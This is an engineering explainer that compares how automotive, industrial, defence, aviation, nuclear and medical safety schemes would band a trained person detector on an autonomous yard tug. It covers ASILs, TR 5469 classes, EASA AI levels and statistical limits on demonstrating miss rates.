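For the function "stop the tug before it reaches a person", the injury could be fatal and people cross the tug's path all shift, so its level is in the bottom row. That row gives level d if the person can step away, as someone upright and looking at the tug can, and level e if not. The team has to design for the kneeling loader, who can't step away, so the function needs level e.

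The last question on the graph is whether the person in the tug's path can get out of the way, and a remote supervisor doesn't improve a kneeling man's chances of doing so. The supervisory and unattended tugs therefore both need level e, and so does the approval tug once it is moving. The graph is of little use for the advisory tug, because the driver does the stopping and the control system may have no stopping function to rate.

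Slowing the tug to 1.5 m/s gives an alert person twice as long to move, but it doesn't help someone who never notices the tug. A fence helps more if it keeps people out except for occasional maintenance, because exposure then changes to "seldom" and the level falls to d, even for a technician who couldn't get away.

### Hazards without a fault

All these levels specify how reliably a function must work, and ISO 26262 defines functional safety in terms of malfunctions. But the detector can miss a kneeling loader when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard in road vehicles under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which deals with foreseeable misuse and with functions that work as designed but not well enough. The 2022 edition (ISO, 2022) extended the scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on the period after the function enters use.

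Under ISO 21448, developers look for situations that can make the system behave dangerously, such as low sun or an unusual posture, then improve the function or restrict its use. They also set criteria for the remaining risk and test against them, but the standard doesn't add another set of letter levels. For the tug, this could mean staging encounters with kneeling workers in February light. Developers could follow an ASIL D process for the detector's code without ever running such tests.

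ISO (2024) added ISO/PAS 8800 for AI, which developers use together with the other two standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes the first step as deciding where ISO 26262 still applies and where it needs adapting. The team then sets separate safety requirements for the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists sources for these requirements, including the range of possible inputs, safety analyses of the AI system, and weaknesses that appear in operation. The requirement "Report a person at 15 m" would need a list of postures, clothing and lighting, which the team would have to extend when the depot changed its uniforms.

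Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, checked which standards cover five known limitations of neural networks. They found that ISO 26262 covers none of them, while ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both cover generalisation, the ability to cope with inputs unlike the training data. The kneeling loader example falls under generalisation.

### Usage levels and technology classes

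Outside the car industry, the main guidance is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted and published the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example scheme with two scales. The first is the usage level, which depends on the AI's position relative to the safety function.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example for the tug |
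|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make automatic decisions | Detector commands the emergency stop |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | Learned program checks the laser scanner for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | Learned tool writes the braking rules |
| B2 | Used only during development, without automatic decisions | Learned tool suggests test scenes |
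| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Detector slows the tug early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Isolated program plans the order of deliveries |

The second scale is the technology class. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but the team can find additional methods for the rest. In Class III, the team can't find methods for the work the standards don't cover. One product can contain components of several classes. The library code that runs a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

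Put together, the two scales decide what the team may do:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing methods are enough | Existing methods plus extra requirements suited to the level | No known methods reduce the risk enough |
| Level D | Existing methods are enough | Existing methods are enough | Existing methods are enough |

The Class III entry describes only what anyone knew how to do when ISO and IEC published the report, though it is sometimes taken to mean "not recommended". A Class III detector could become Class II with no change to its weights if someone found a convincing way to check it. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning once the product is in use.

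To put the tug's detector in Class II, the team works through three stages: collecting the data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, the team chooses the properties it wants, finds methods that can establish them, and sets acceptance criteria. At the data stage, the property might be that the images include every posture people adopt in the yard. The method would be to audit the images against a list of those postures, with a minimum number of images for each.

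A backup scanner helps less here than it does under ASIL decomposition. It could move the detector from A1 to C if the risk would still be acceptable when the detector failed. The report's example of level C is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. But Class III has no accepted methods at level C either, so the team would still have to show that the detector was Class II, or separate it thoroughly enough to claim level D.

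Level D is also hard to claim for advice that people act on. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) discusses the scheme in connection with a tool that shows operators where leaking gas may spread, and notes that existing measures suffice at level D. But if operators use the prediction to decide where to go, it seems to affect safety at least indirectly. The advisory tug has the same problem, because its driver might brake only when the detector sounds the warning.

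André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, criticised a draft of the scheme in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They objected that the usage levels do not reflect how dangerous the whole system is. They also found the classes circular, because each class depends not on the technology's own features but on whether functional-safety standards can handle it, and those standards barely mention AI.

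The first objection is right that the usage level doesn't account for severity, since it would be the same for a tug and a toy tractor. But the published table requires teams to derive the extra requirements from the risk-reduction methods in existing standards, which account for severity through the SIL or performance level. The usage level is therefore best used alongside the integrity level, not in place of it.

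The circularity is harder to answer. The published report refers readers to factors such as explainability and the complexity of the surroundings, but the definitions of the three classes still depend on what standards and methods can achieve. Two honest teams could put the same detector in different classes because one knew of a test that the other did not.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification meant to turn this guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as the joint work of the international committees for AI and for functional safety. The first part will contain the requirements, and teams are to use it alongside the existing functional-safety standards, according to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains the examples,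 and the voting and comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The hydrogen paper still describes TS 22440 as under development. For now, a tug maker can cite TR 5469 to support its reasoning but can't claim to have met a requirement in it.

### Mapping onto the defence scheme

A company that sells the same tug to a depot and to an army would like to convert one band into the other. This works for some bands because both are defined by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Performance level e and SIL 3 both allow between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and level d and SIL 2 also share a range.

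The defence scheme has no such common unit. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, find no direct alignment between the two standards' risk levels. They instead propose borrowing ISO 26262's safety measures and analyses for military vehicles, but only for electrical and electronic systems. The tug example shows why they were wise not to attempt a conversion table.

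| Version of the tug | ASIL | Software criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory; driver keeps watch | B | 3 (open to challenge) |
| Supervisory | D | 1 |
| Unattended, no scanner | D | 1 |
| Unattended, no scanner, people rarely in the yard (E2) | B | 1 |
| Unattended, with a scanner that covers every hazard | D for the scanner, QM for the detector | 2 for the detector |

The fourth row shows that an ASIL can't be converted directly to an index value, although the first three rows suggest that D equals 1 and B equals 3. In the fourth row, people are seldom in the yard, so the ASIL sum is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, which gives B. The index stays at 1 because exposure isn't one of its inputs and the software has as much control as before.

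The last row matters more to anyone developing a learned component. Under both schemes, the independent scanner lowers the level required of the detector, but by very different amounts. Under ISO 26262, the detector can drop to QM, where the developer's normal quality process is enough. Under the defence scheme, it drops one step to 2, which still requires design analysis and in-depth safety testing. A supplier who relied on the ISO 26262 result could reach the army's review with a well-documented scanner and almost no safety evidence about the detector.

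## Banding by how work is divided between human and AI

The defence and automotive schemes treat people mainly as a possible way to prevent a mishap, since an operator could step in or a driver could steer away. European aviation classifies the person's role separately, and engineers use that classification alongside severity.

### Why give the role its own scale?

Suppose a team fits the same trained detector to the advisory tug and the unattended tug. For the advisory tug, much of the evidence has to address whether the driver hears and understands the warning, and notices people when no warning comes. The unattended tug has no driver, so the team has to show that the detector will detect everyone who might enter the yard, or that something else will stop the tug. Either tug can kill someone, so a severity rating alone isn't enough to decide which kind of evidence to collect.

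In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly wants the assurance effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. A software tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification if people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check. For example, a program that identifies worn trailer couplings from photographs would need little evidence if a fitter inspects every coupling anyway, and much more if the fitter inspects only the ones the program identifies.

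### The six aviation levels

EASA set out the levels in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). It drew on a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, which divided the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. EASA then added a scale of authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

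| Level | What the AI does | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: Human augmentation | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B: Human assistance | Helps the person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A: Cooperation | Carries out actions under the person's direction; the person can check every decision and stop every action | Full |
| 2B: Collaboration | Takes some decisions itself; the person supervises and can stop every action | Partial |
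| 3A: Safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the person can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited |
| 3B: Non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no person involved | None |

EASA classes a program that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change as 1B. If the AI decides to continue a landing and the pilot can still break it off, the system is 2A. EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot and reallocates tasks during the flight. Its example of 3A is a fleet of drones whose operator ends one drone's flight when an alert comes in.

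In the concept paper, 3B means that nobody is involved who could override the system, so a machine with a stop button but no one near it is 3B. This differs slightly from the labels people often use, "overridable" for 3A and "non-overridable" for 3B.

An applicant who is unsure between two levels must choose the higher one, and a system with several functions gets the highest level that any of them reaches. The level reflects the most the system can do, so it doesn't fall when the pilot switches off some of the automation. EASA warns applicants not to divide a system into very small functions, because nobody was meant to supervise some of these, and they would raise the level needlessly.

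### How level combines with severity

EASA has four groups of assurance objectives that an applicant must demonstrate. Every application must go through the first, the trustworthiness analysis, which includes the safety, security and ethics assessments. The depth of the other three (AI assurance, human factors, and mitigation of the remaining risk) can vary with the AI level and the criticality.

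Each objective first applies at 1A, 1B, 2A or 2B and continues to apply at every higher level up to 2B, where the 2024 guidance stops. Human factors is most closely tied to the levels, since EASA used its human-factors guidance to split level 2 into 2A and 2B. A 2B system has to share an understanding of the situation with the person and adjust who does what during the work, while the developer of a 1A display has nothing comparable to demonstrate. Ethics objectives may also come to depend on level. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, shows some starting at level 1 and others only at level 2.

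The AI level helps determine which objectives apply, and the assurance level, which reflects severity, determines how strictly they apply. For airborne equipment, assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D. Depending on the assurance level, the applicant must meet an objective and have the work checked independently, must meet it without that check, or may decide whether to meet it. The AI level and the assurance level are largely independent, and EASA points out that even an application at AI level 1A can be safety-critical.

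For now, severity has the stronger effect, because EASA will reject any learned item at assurance level A or B, whatever its AI level. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. It also does not let applicants reduce the assurance level of an item inside the learned part of a system. This appears to rule out the ASIL decomposition that lets carmakers leave a detector at QM. EASA says it will revisit these limits once it has more experience.

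### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA turned the guidance into a rule proposal in November 2025, with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the European Union's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an aviation training-press article, EASA explains that the proposal classifies AI systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. The proposal would also bar systems in certified environments from learning during operation. In *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), which cites the concept paper, the British Military Aviation Authority similarly expects systems that adapt in use to be very hard to certify.

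The 2025 proposal is generic. A second proposal was due in 2026 to write it into the rules for each branch of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work doesn't mention the second proposal, but it adds a level 0 for AI that processes information with no direct user contact and no link to a decision.

The 2024 guidance left level 3 for later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the concept paper that covers this level, including operations in which the person is remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. The concept papers aren't binding, but according to the agency's roadmap, EASA has already been applying the first two in certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

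The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has a more basic objection to the scheme. It told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving an AI even limited operational authority. On that view, the problem starts at level 2B, where the person's authority drops from full to partial. The pilots have reason to argue about this now, because manufacturers will treat level 2B as something they can build once a regulator publishes requirements for it, although EASA could reply that a level only describes a system and doesn't approve it.

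### The four tugs

A yard tug isn't an aircraft, but the levels are general enough to apply.

| Version of the tug | Aviation level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 1A or 1B | 1A if the detector only draws a box round each person on a screen; 1B if its sounder means "brake" |
| Approval | 2A | The driver decides, and the tug then carries out the move |
| Supervisory, one tug per supervisor | 2B at best | The tug decides; the supervisor must be able to stop every action |
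| Supervisory, four tugs per supervisor | 3A | Nobody can watch every action; the supervisor depends on alerts |
| Unattended, with or without a scanner | 3B | No person is involved |

The supervisory rows show that the band depends little on the software. Level 2 requires that the person can intervene in every decision or action, which a supervisor who watches four tugs in turn can't do. A depot manager could therefore move the tug from 2B to 3A by changing the staff roster, without changing the software. Even one supervisor per tug is enough only at the lower speed, because at 3 m/s the supervisor can't save someone who walks towards the tug.

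Level 3A also depends on alerts, but the system raises no alert when it fails to detect a person, so a 3A tug may be no safer than a 3B tug for that hazard.

The last row shows a different problem with the AI level, which doesn't measure danger. The laser scanner could save the loader's life, but it has no effect on the level because it isn't a person. An unattended tug on a fenced route where nobody can be hurt is also 3B. EASA therefore pairs the AI level with the assurance level. A detector that alone prevents a death would probably have an assurance level of A or B and exceed EASA's initial limit. The advisory tug might fall within the limit if the team could show that a missing warning only makes the driver's job harder. It is disputed whether a driver's presence justifies that lower rating.

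### The US Army's version

Mutuel's 2024 briefing for the US Army's aviation safety office lists EASA's six levels, 1A to 3B, under nearly the same names, although her slides don't credit EASA. She pairs four of them with levels from a military handbook on AI for command and control. The handbook's label for 2B is "AI Primary". Its label for both 3A and 3B is "Solo AI", even though a person can override the system at 3A. That label seems realistic for 3A, since the person steps in only occasionally.

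Mutuel expects developers to seek "materiel release", the Army's process for confirming that equipment is safe, meets its requirements and can be maintained before soldiers receive it, for systems at levels 1 to 3A. She doesn't promise that any will pass. She also suggests that existing safety requirements probably don't suit AI-enabled systems. For now, the levels mainly give the Army a vocabulary, because the slides don't attach particular tests or analyses to each one.

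Civil aviation may be slower. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at 3B before 2050. The Army's slides give no dates, but if Mitchell is right, the Army may have to work out how to certify a 3A system without a civil example to follow.

### Crossing role with consequence

Nuclear regulators also have to ask how much the AI may do and how bad a failure would be. The Canadian, UK and US regulators published a joint paper in September 2024 on developing AI for nuclear uses. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the UK regulator commissioned from the British safety consultancy Adelard, proposes four levels of autonomy and explains why each is harder to justify than the one before.

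| Level | What the AI does | What makes it hard to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts; the operator interprets them | Omissions and bias are hard to spot |
| Advice | Suggests actions; the operator must accept them | The operator can't easily check the reasons |
| Limited control | Takes simple, bounded actions; the operator can veto them | The kinds of failure are predictable, but not when they will happen |
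| Full autonomy | Plans complex sequences of actions with little oversight | Nobody can list every possible sequence, so a monitor can only react |

The developer addresses the consequences of failure in the safety argument, and can argue that a failure of the AI would be tolerable, that other safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the AI prevents worse risks than it creates. Adelard thinks full autonomy is likely to be acceptable only where every possible behaviour is safe, for example because the system has no safety significance or because a robot works inside an enclosure. The report recommends that researchers develop assurance techniques for systems up to limited control before tackling full autonomy.

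Adelard's scale also measures something slightly different from EASA's. Suppose the unattended tug follows a fixed program and its detector can only command a stop. EASA's scheme classes the tug as 3B because nobody is there. The detector's single command looks more like limited control on Adelard's scale, although that level expects an operator and the tug has none. Adelard concedes that real systems may not fit one category. Knowing the range of commands helps in a hazard analysis, because a team can work through the consequences of one command far more easily than those of a whole route.

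In medicine, one grid combines role and consequence. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators coordinate their rules, published it in 2014 for software that is itself a medical device. Its highest-impact category is IV.

| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
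| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

"Treats or diagnoses" means the output leads to immediate or near-term action. "Drives" covers output that guides the next test or treatment, including output that flags early signs of disease, and "informs" covers output that only adds to what the clinician knows. The sepsis warning for premature babies would be category III if it prompts further tests, but category IV fits better if staff start treatment as soon as it sounds.

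The medical grid classifies an output by its consequences, whether or not a clinician reads it first. When the advisory tug's sounder goes off, the driver has 4 seconds to brake and someone may die, so by analogy the tug belongs in category IV, the top of the grid. On the aviation scale it is no higher than 1B, the second-lowest of six levels. The medical rating seems more accurate here, because a driver with 4 seconds has little time to check the warning.

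### When the adviser becomes the decision-maker

All these schemes start from the system's intended use, but people may come to use it differently. A driver who starts to brake at every warning, and only then, is letting the detector decide when to brake. EASA's rule that the level reflects the system's highest capability doesn't account for this change, because the driver's behavior has changed while the detector can still only sound a warning.

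Adelard describes several ways users can come to rely too much on an AI system. They may assume that it works equally well on every kind of input, or doubt their own ability to do a complex task. They may learn to trust it on easy cases and then meet a hard one. Their trust may also stay the same while its performance declines. Employers can add to the problem if they buy the AI to increase throughput or employ less skilled staff, who are less able to catch its mistakes. Too many false alarms can instead lead to disuse.

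EASA's 2024 objectives require applicants to ensure that a system carries no risk of creating over-reliance, and to assess whether its users will lose their skills. In 2026 EASA suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. These checks are sensible, but applicants complete them before users have worked with the system for long.

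Defenders of the levels reply that a regulator or operator can reassess them using operating data. EASA's objectives already provide for part of this by requiring applicants to decide which data to record for continuing safety assessment, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that the design's assumptions still hold. "The driver keeps watch" could be one of those assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes reassessment in its T0 to T5 scale for robots. At T5, someone must run a process for deciding whether the existing evidence still justifies the robot's authority. Reserving this for the top level is odd, because a simple advisory system can also gain more influence than anyone intended.

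How well reassessment works depends on what the depot records. A high rate of agreement between driver and detector is weak evidence of over-reliance, because a careful driver would also agree with a good detector. Braking at false warnings isn't much better evidence, since an unnecessary stop does little harm and is often wise. Cases where the detector misses somebody are more informative, but they are rare. Suppose the tug meets 200 people a day and the detector misses one in a thousand. The depot would record 13 misses in a quarter with 65 working days, provided a scanner or video review picks them all up. Even if the driver brakes in time on all 13 occasions, the true failure rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. If the driver does fail to brake in time, the depot may learn about the drift from an accident.

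The timing of the driver's braking gives an earlier signal. At every encounter that needs braking, not only the 13 misses, the tug can log whether the driver starts to brake before or after the sounder goes off. If the driver braked first in 70% of encounters in January and in 15% by June, the driver has almost certainly started to wait for the sound. The depot could then silence the sounder and push a dummy into the tug's path to test whether the driver still sees people without the warning.

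So the reply is sound if the developer records the driver's behaviour as well as the detector's, and sets the threshold for action before anyone has a reason to argue about it. It also matters who monitors the system. Under the proposal in Mutuel's slides, the Army commands that receive an AI system would be responsible for monitoring it. Those commands are best placed to see how soldiers use the equipment, but they would also have to report it if their own people stopped checking the system.

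## Whether a learned component should be banded differently from other software

Replacing the tug's trained detector with a hand-written program that did the same job would not change the tug's software criticality index or its ASIL. Both depend on what happens when the function fails and who or what could step in, not on how it was built. Some engineers think this is right and that learning should change only the evidence a developer has to produce. Others, including the European Union's legislators, treat learning as a reason for a stricter class.

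### One band for all software

On the first view, a band measures how much harm a failure could cause, and a collision kills the loader whether the error was in a written rule or a trained weight. The Navy paper on delivery robots takes the same view of the software criticality index. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that authorities should certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system. It said the label "AI" doesn't justify a lower level of control or understanding.

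The pilots' version is strict because they also consider a system unsuitable for aircraft or air traffic control if nobody can follow its reasoning. Many neural networks would therefore fail the common process.

A class based on technique also needs a definition of the technique, and that definition can easily include too much. The Navy's test for "AI type" functions, for example, could cover a fitted table of brake pressures that any engineer can read.

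### A stricter class for learned parts

The opposing argument starts from the limits of testing. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that a learned system's specification is only implied by its data and training objective, and ask what a tester would then verify it against. They add that no practical data set covers everything that can happen, so performance in real use is necessarily lower than in tests. "Necessarily" is slightly too strong, because a team could fill its tests with kneeling workers and low sun until they were harder than conditions in the yard, though few test sets are that hard.

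Several bodies limit the use of AI because of this uncertainty. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe. Its guidance, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), also says that under current IEC 61508 practice, AI components may not directly implement safety-related applications. Class III in TR 5469 has a similar effect, since it covers AI whose risk cannot be reduced enough by any known method.

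EASA still uses severity to set a learned item's assurance level, as for other software, but it does not accept learned items at the top two levels. It cites its limited experience and the lack of an accepted way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives.

The EU's new Machinery Regulation contains the clearest example of a class based on technique. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that need third-party assessment. These include vehicle lifts, cartridge-operated fixing tools, and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The regulation's requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), a manufacturer of safety equipment.

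It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a detector whose weights the supplier freezes before delivery. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that it does, because the evolution happened during training and its results appear in operation. On that reading, most machine-learning components in machinery would have to meet the stricter requirements. Intertek may be right, but it would gain business from this reading, so a tug maker should get a second opinion. If the laser scanner performs the safety stop and the detector only slows the tug early, the maker could argue that the detector no longer ensures a safety function and falls outside the category on either reading.

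### Where the choice matters

For the tug, the two positions often lead to the same decision.

| Detector's job | Same band, different evidence | Stricter class or ban |
|---|---|---|
| Sole protection against a death | Top band; the team can't produce the evidence, so no approval | No approval |
| Works alongside a scanner that covers every hazard | Lower band; evidence suited to a learned part | Approval possible, perhaps after outside assessment |
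| Warns a driver who keeps watch | Middle band; good test results may be enough | Outside assessment or a higher band |
| Plans deliveries, with no effect on safety | No safety band | No extra class |

The two approaches agree in the first and last rows and differ most over the driver's warning. For that warning, a team using a common band could approve the detector on its own test results, while a stricter class could add an outside assessor or more tasks.

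If someone devises a convincing way to check a neural network, the next project can use it under a common band, whereas under a ban the regulator has to amend the rule first.

A ban can also exclude a useful system. The IET accepts that AI can sometimes detect threats that nobody could detect before, and that this benefit may outweigh an occasional wrong decision when the consequences are low. If an advisory detector becomes too expensive to certify, the depot may leave its driver with no warning.

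A common band has the weakness that somebody must judge the evidence, and the IET says there is no generally agreed body of knowledge on what is sufficient. A persuasive supplier could therefore get a component accepted on weak evidence. Severity still seems the better basis for the band, but EASA's temporary limit is sensible while nobody can say what evidence would be enough for the highest band. The answer also depends partly on whether a team can quantify how often a learned component fails.

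### Where a failure probability would come from

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation guidance sets numerical targets for hardware but deliberately avoids the idea of failure probability for conventional software, relying instead on rigorous development. Pai expects regulators to require both rigorous development and numerical targets for learned components.

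A trained network with frozen weights is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. Chance comes from which images it receives. Pai defines the failure probability as the total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. A detector that misses only kneeling workers would have a high failure probability in the coupling bay and a very low one on the perimeter road, with identical weights. A failure probability therefore describes a detector in a particular yard, and the team may not have either yet during a preliminary hazard analysis.

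### How many clean encounters are enough?

Once a prototype exists, the simplest test is to count encounters without a miss. Suppose the detector misses a fraction p of the people it meets, and the encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the team needs n large enough that a detector this bad would get through only 5% of the time:

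(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. With the 200 encounters a day assumed earlier, the tug would need:

| Miss rate to rule out | Encounters without a miss | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,500 (nearly six years) |

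A single miss raises the requirement to about 4.7/p, or 4,700 encounters for one in a thousand.

Integrity levels use failures per hour, so the team has to convert the detector's miss rate per encounter. Over an eight-hour shift, 200 encounters is 25 an hour, and a miss rate of one in a thousand means a missed person every 40 hours. SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If every miss counts as dangerous, the detector must miss fewer than one person in 25 million. Showing that would take 75 million encounters without a miss, or more than 1,400 years at this depot.

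Adding a laser scanner that catches all but one in 1,000 of the people the detector misses would allow the detector to miss one person in 25,000. The team could demonstrate that rate with 75,000 encounters, in about a year and a half. The scanner needs its own evidence, and the calculation fails if both devices miss kneeling workers. But it shows why the Navy paper advised designers to reduce the software's authority.

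The team can't measure a failure probability at the concept stage, but it can work out what probability the design would need and whether anyone could ever demonstrate it. It helps to know both before buying hardware such as cameras.

### Four ways to misuse the bound

If only 100 of 10,000 test images contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone has a test accuracy of 99%. Accuracy is also measured per image, so even a good figure doesn't show how many people the tug meets in an hour or how many images of each person it gets.

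Video frames of the same person are correlated, so 3,000 frames of 30 people walking past are much closer to 30 independent encounters than to 3,000. Thirty encounters without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 10%.

In Pai's example, a taxiing aircraft uses a camera to detect "No Entry" signs, and the system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of 12 images. The system may miss a sign in no more than two taxi operations in 10,000. If misses were independent from image to image, a detector that missed the sign in 10% of images would leave only about one sign in 20,000 unconfirmed. But if the detector misses a sign in all 12 images whenever it misses it in one, as it might when the sign is faded, the same 10% miss rate would leave one sign in ten unconfirmed.

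Pai concedes that video frames aren't independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements, and wants developers to verify them, including the whole-system requirement, on realistic sequences. This is reasonable as long as nobody quotes the per-image figure alone. Pai calculates that estimating even that figure to within 1.2 percentage points, at 99.9% confidence, takes 26,393 independent samples.

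A learned component can perform worse when its environment changes. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a road-scene detector on a standard set of 10,000 photographs. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in them, and did equally well in clear daylight. On rainy nights it found 58%, and in fog at dawn or dusk it found only five of 22 people. The overall figure is very precise, but it would badly mislead anyone who drives in fog.

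The yard has the same problem. If only ten of the 3,000 encounters without a miss involved a kneeling worker, the team has ruled out a miss rate above one in a thousand for the mixture it tested, but only a rate above 26% for kneeling workers.

The bound applies to the weights the team tested. After retraining, the detector may find the kneeling loader but miss someone it used to find, so the count starts again. The IET suggests automated tests that recheck the original pass criteria after each change. These catch many regressions, but the recorded scenes become weaker evidence as developers tune the detector to pass them.

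Repeating a trial until a version passes causes a subtler error. A detector with a true miss rate of one in a thousand has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. If the team retrains after every failed trial and ends up testing ten versions, all with that same miss rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The hazard log should therefore record the failed versions too. EASA told Halldale that its proposed rules would allow updates only through a controlled and documented process, which would at least make it possible to count the attempts.

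### Recent attempts to supply numbers

To account for the changing environment, CUBICS divides the operating domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keeps a separate failure-rate estimate for each. If the system assigns an 80% probability to one situation and 20% to another, a miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second. CUBICS then combines the estimates, weighting each by how often its situation occurs. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 operating cycles, the method recovered the failure rates set in the simulation, so the arithmetic works when the method's assumptions hold.

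The main assumption is that the failure rate is roughly constant within a situation and that each person in it is an independent trial. The 22 people in the fog could have come from a handful of photographs, so even that small sample may provide less evidence than its size suggests. The situations also have to be divided by every factor that affects the failure rate. Sorting the tug's encounters by weather and light, for example, would not separate kneeling workers from standing ones.

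When there is very little data, the CUBICS estimate depends mostly on its starting assumption. The test set had only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS starts by assuming a 50% chance of detection, so this one miss lowers its estimate only to 33%. Herd and colleagues mark the estimate as highly uncertain and call for more tests. A hazard analyst should take that uncertainty into account and not rely on the 33% figure.

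*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also requires developers to quantify the uncertainty in a perception component's failure rate, because a reliable component fails too rarely to give them much data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the risk estimate during operation. Its method measures how far incoming data have shifted from the training data and feeds the result into a Bayesian network with the system's other causes of failure. The estimate is only as good as the link between shift and error. For example, a perception component might miss a man kneeling in ordinary daylight, but his presence may barely change the statistics used to measure shift.

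*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands in place of precise probabilities for general-purpose AI. Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how often a sequence of failures would damage a reactor core, normally combines the failure rates of parts. But a neural network has no parts with known failure rates, and an advanced AI may fail in ways that its designers never listed. Assessors therefore trace paths from a system's capabilities to harm, place each path in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, often an order of magnitude wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions.

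Much of the argument doesn't apply to the tug's detector, which can't rewrite itself or look for new ways to fail. The bands suit an early analysis, when "between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000" may be the most precise estimate anyone can defend. But the bands still rely on expert judgement, and the method assumes that experts can at least get the order of magnitude right.

### Whether analysts agree

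Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, found that different assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that the ratings still varied widely after long reflection. They studied leisure activities and travel, so engineers with shared definitions and a common hazard log may do better. But engineers have less past experience with learned components on which to base agreement. On the tug, a disagreement of one column, between Occasional and Remote, would change the risk rating for a possible death from High to Serious.

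Analysts who use numbers can disagree too. Pai adapted the taxiing example from an earlier team's analysis and found that the team had confused a missing alert with the loss of the alerting system. The team had also accepted a per-image miss rate of up to 19% and required five detections out of 12 to confirm a sign. By Pai's formula, that combination would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice his limit. He could find the discrepancy because the team had published its arithmetic, whereas two analysts who both write "Remote" may disagree by as much without noticing.

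## Whether a human in the loop may lower the band

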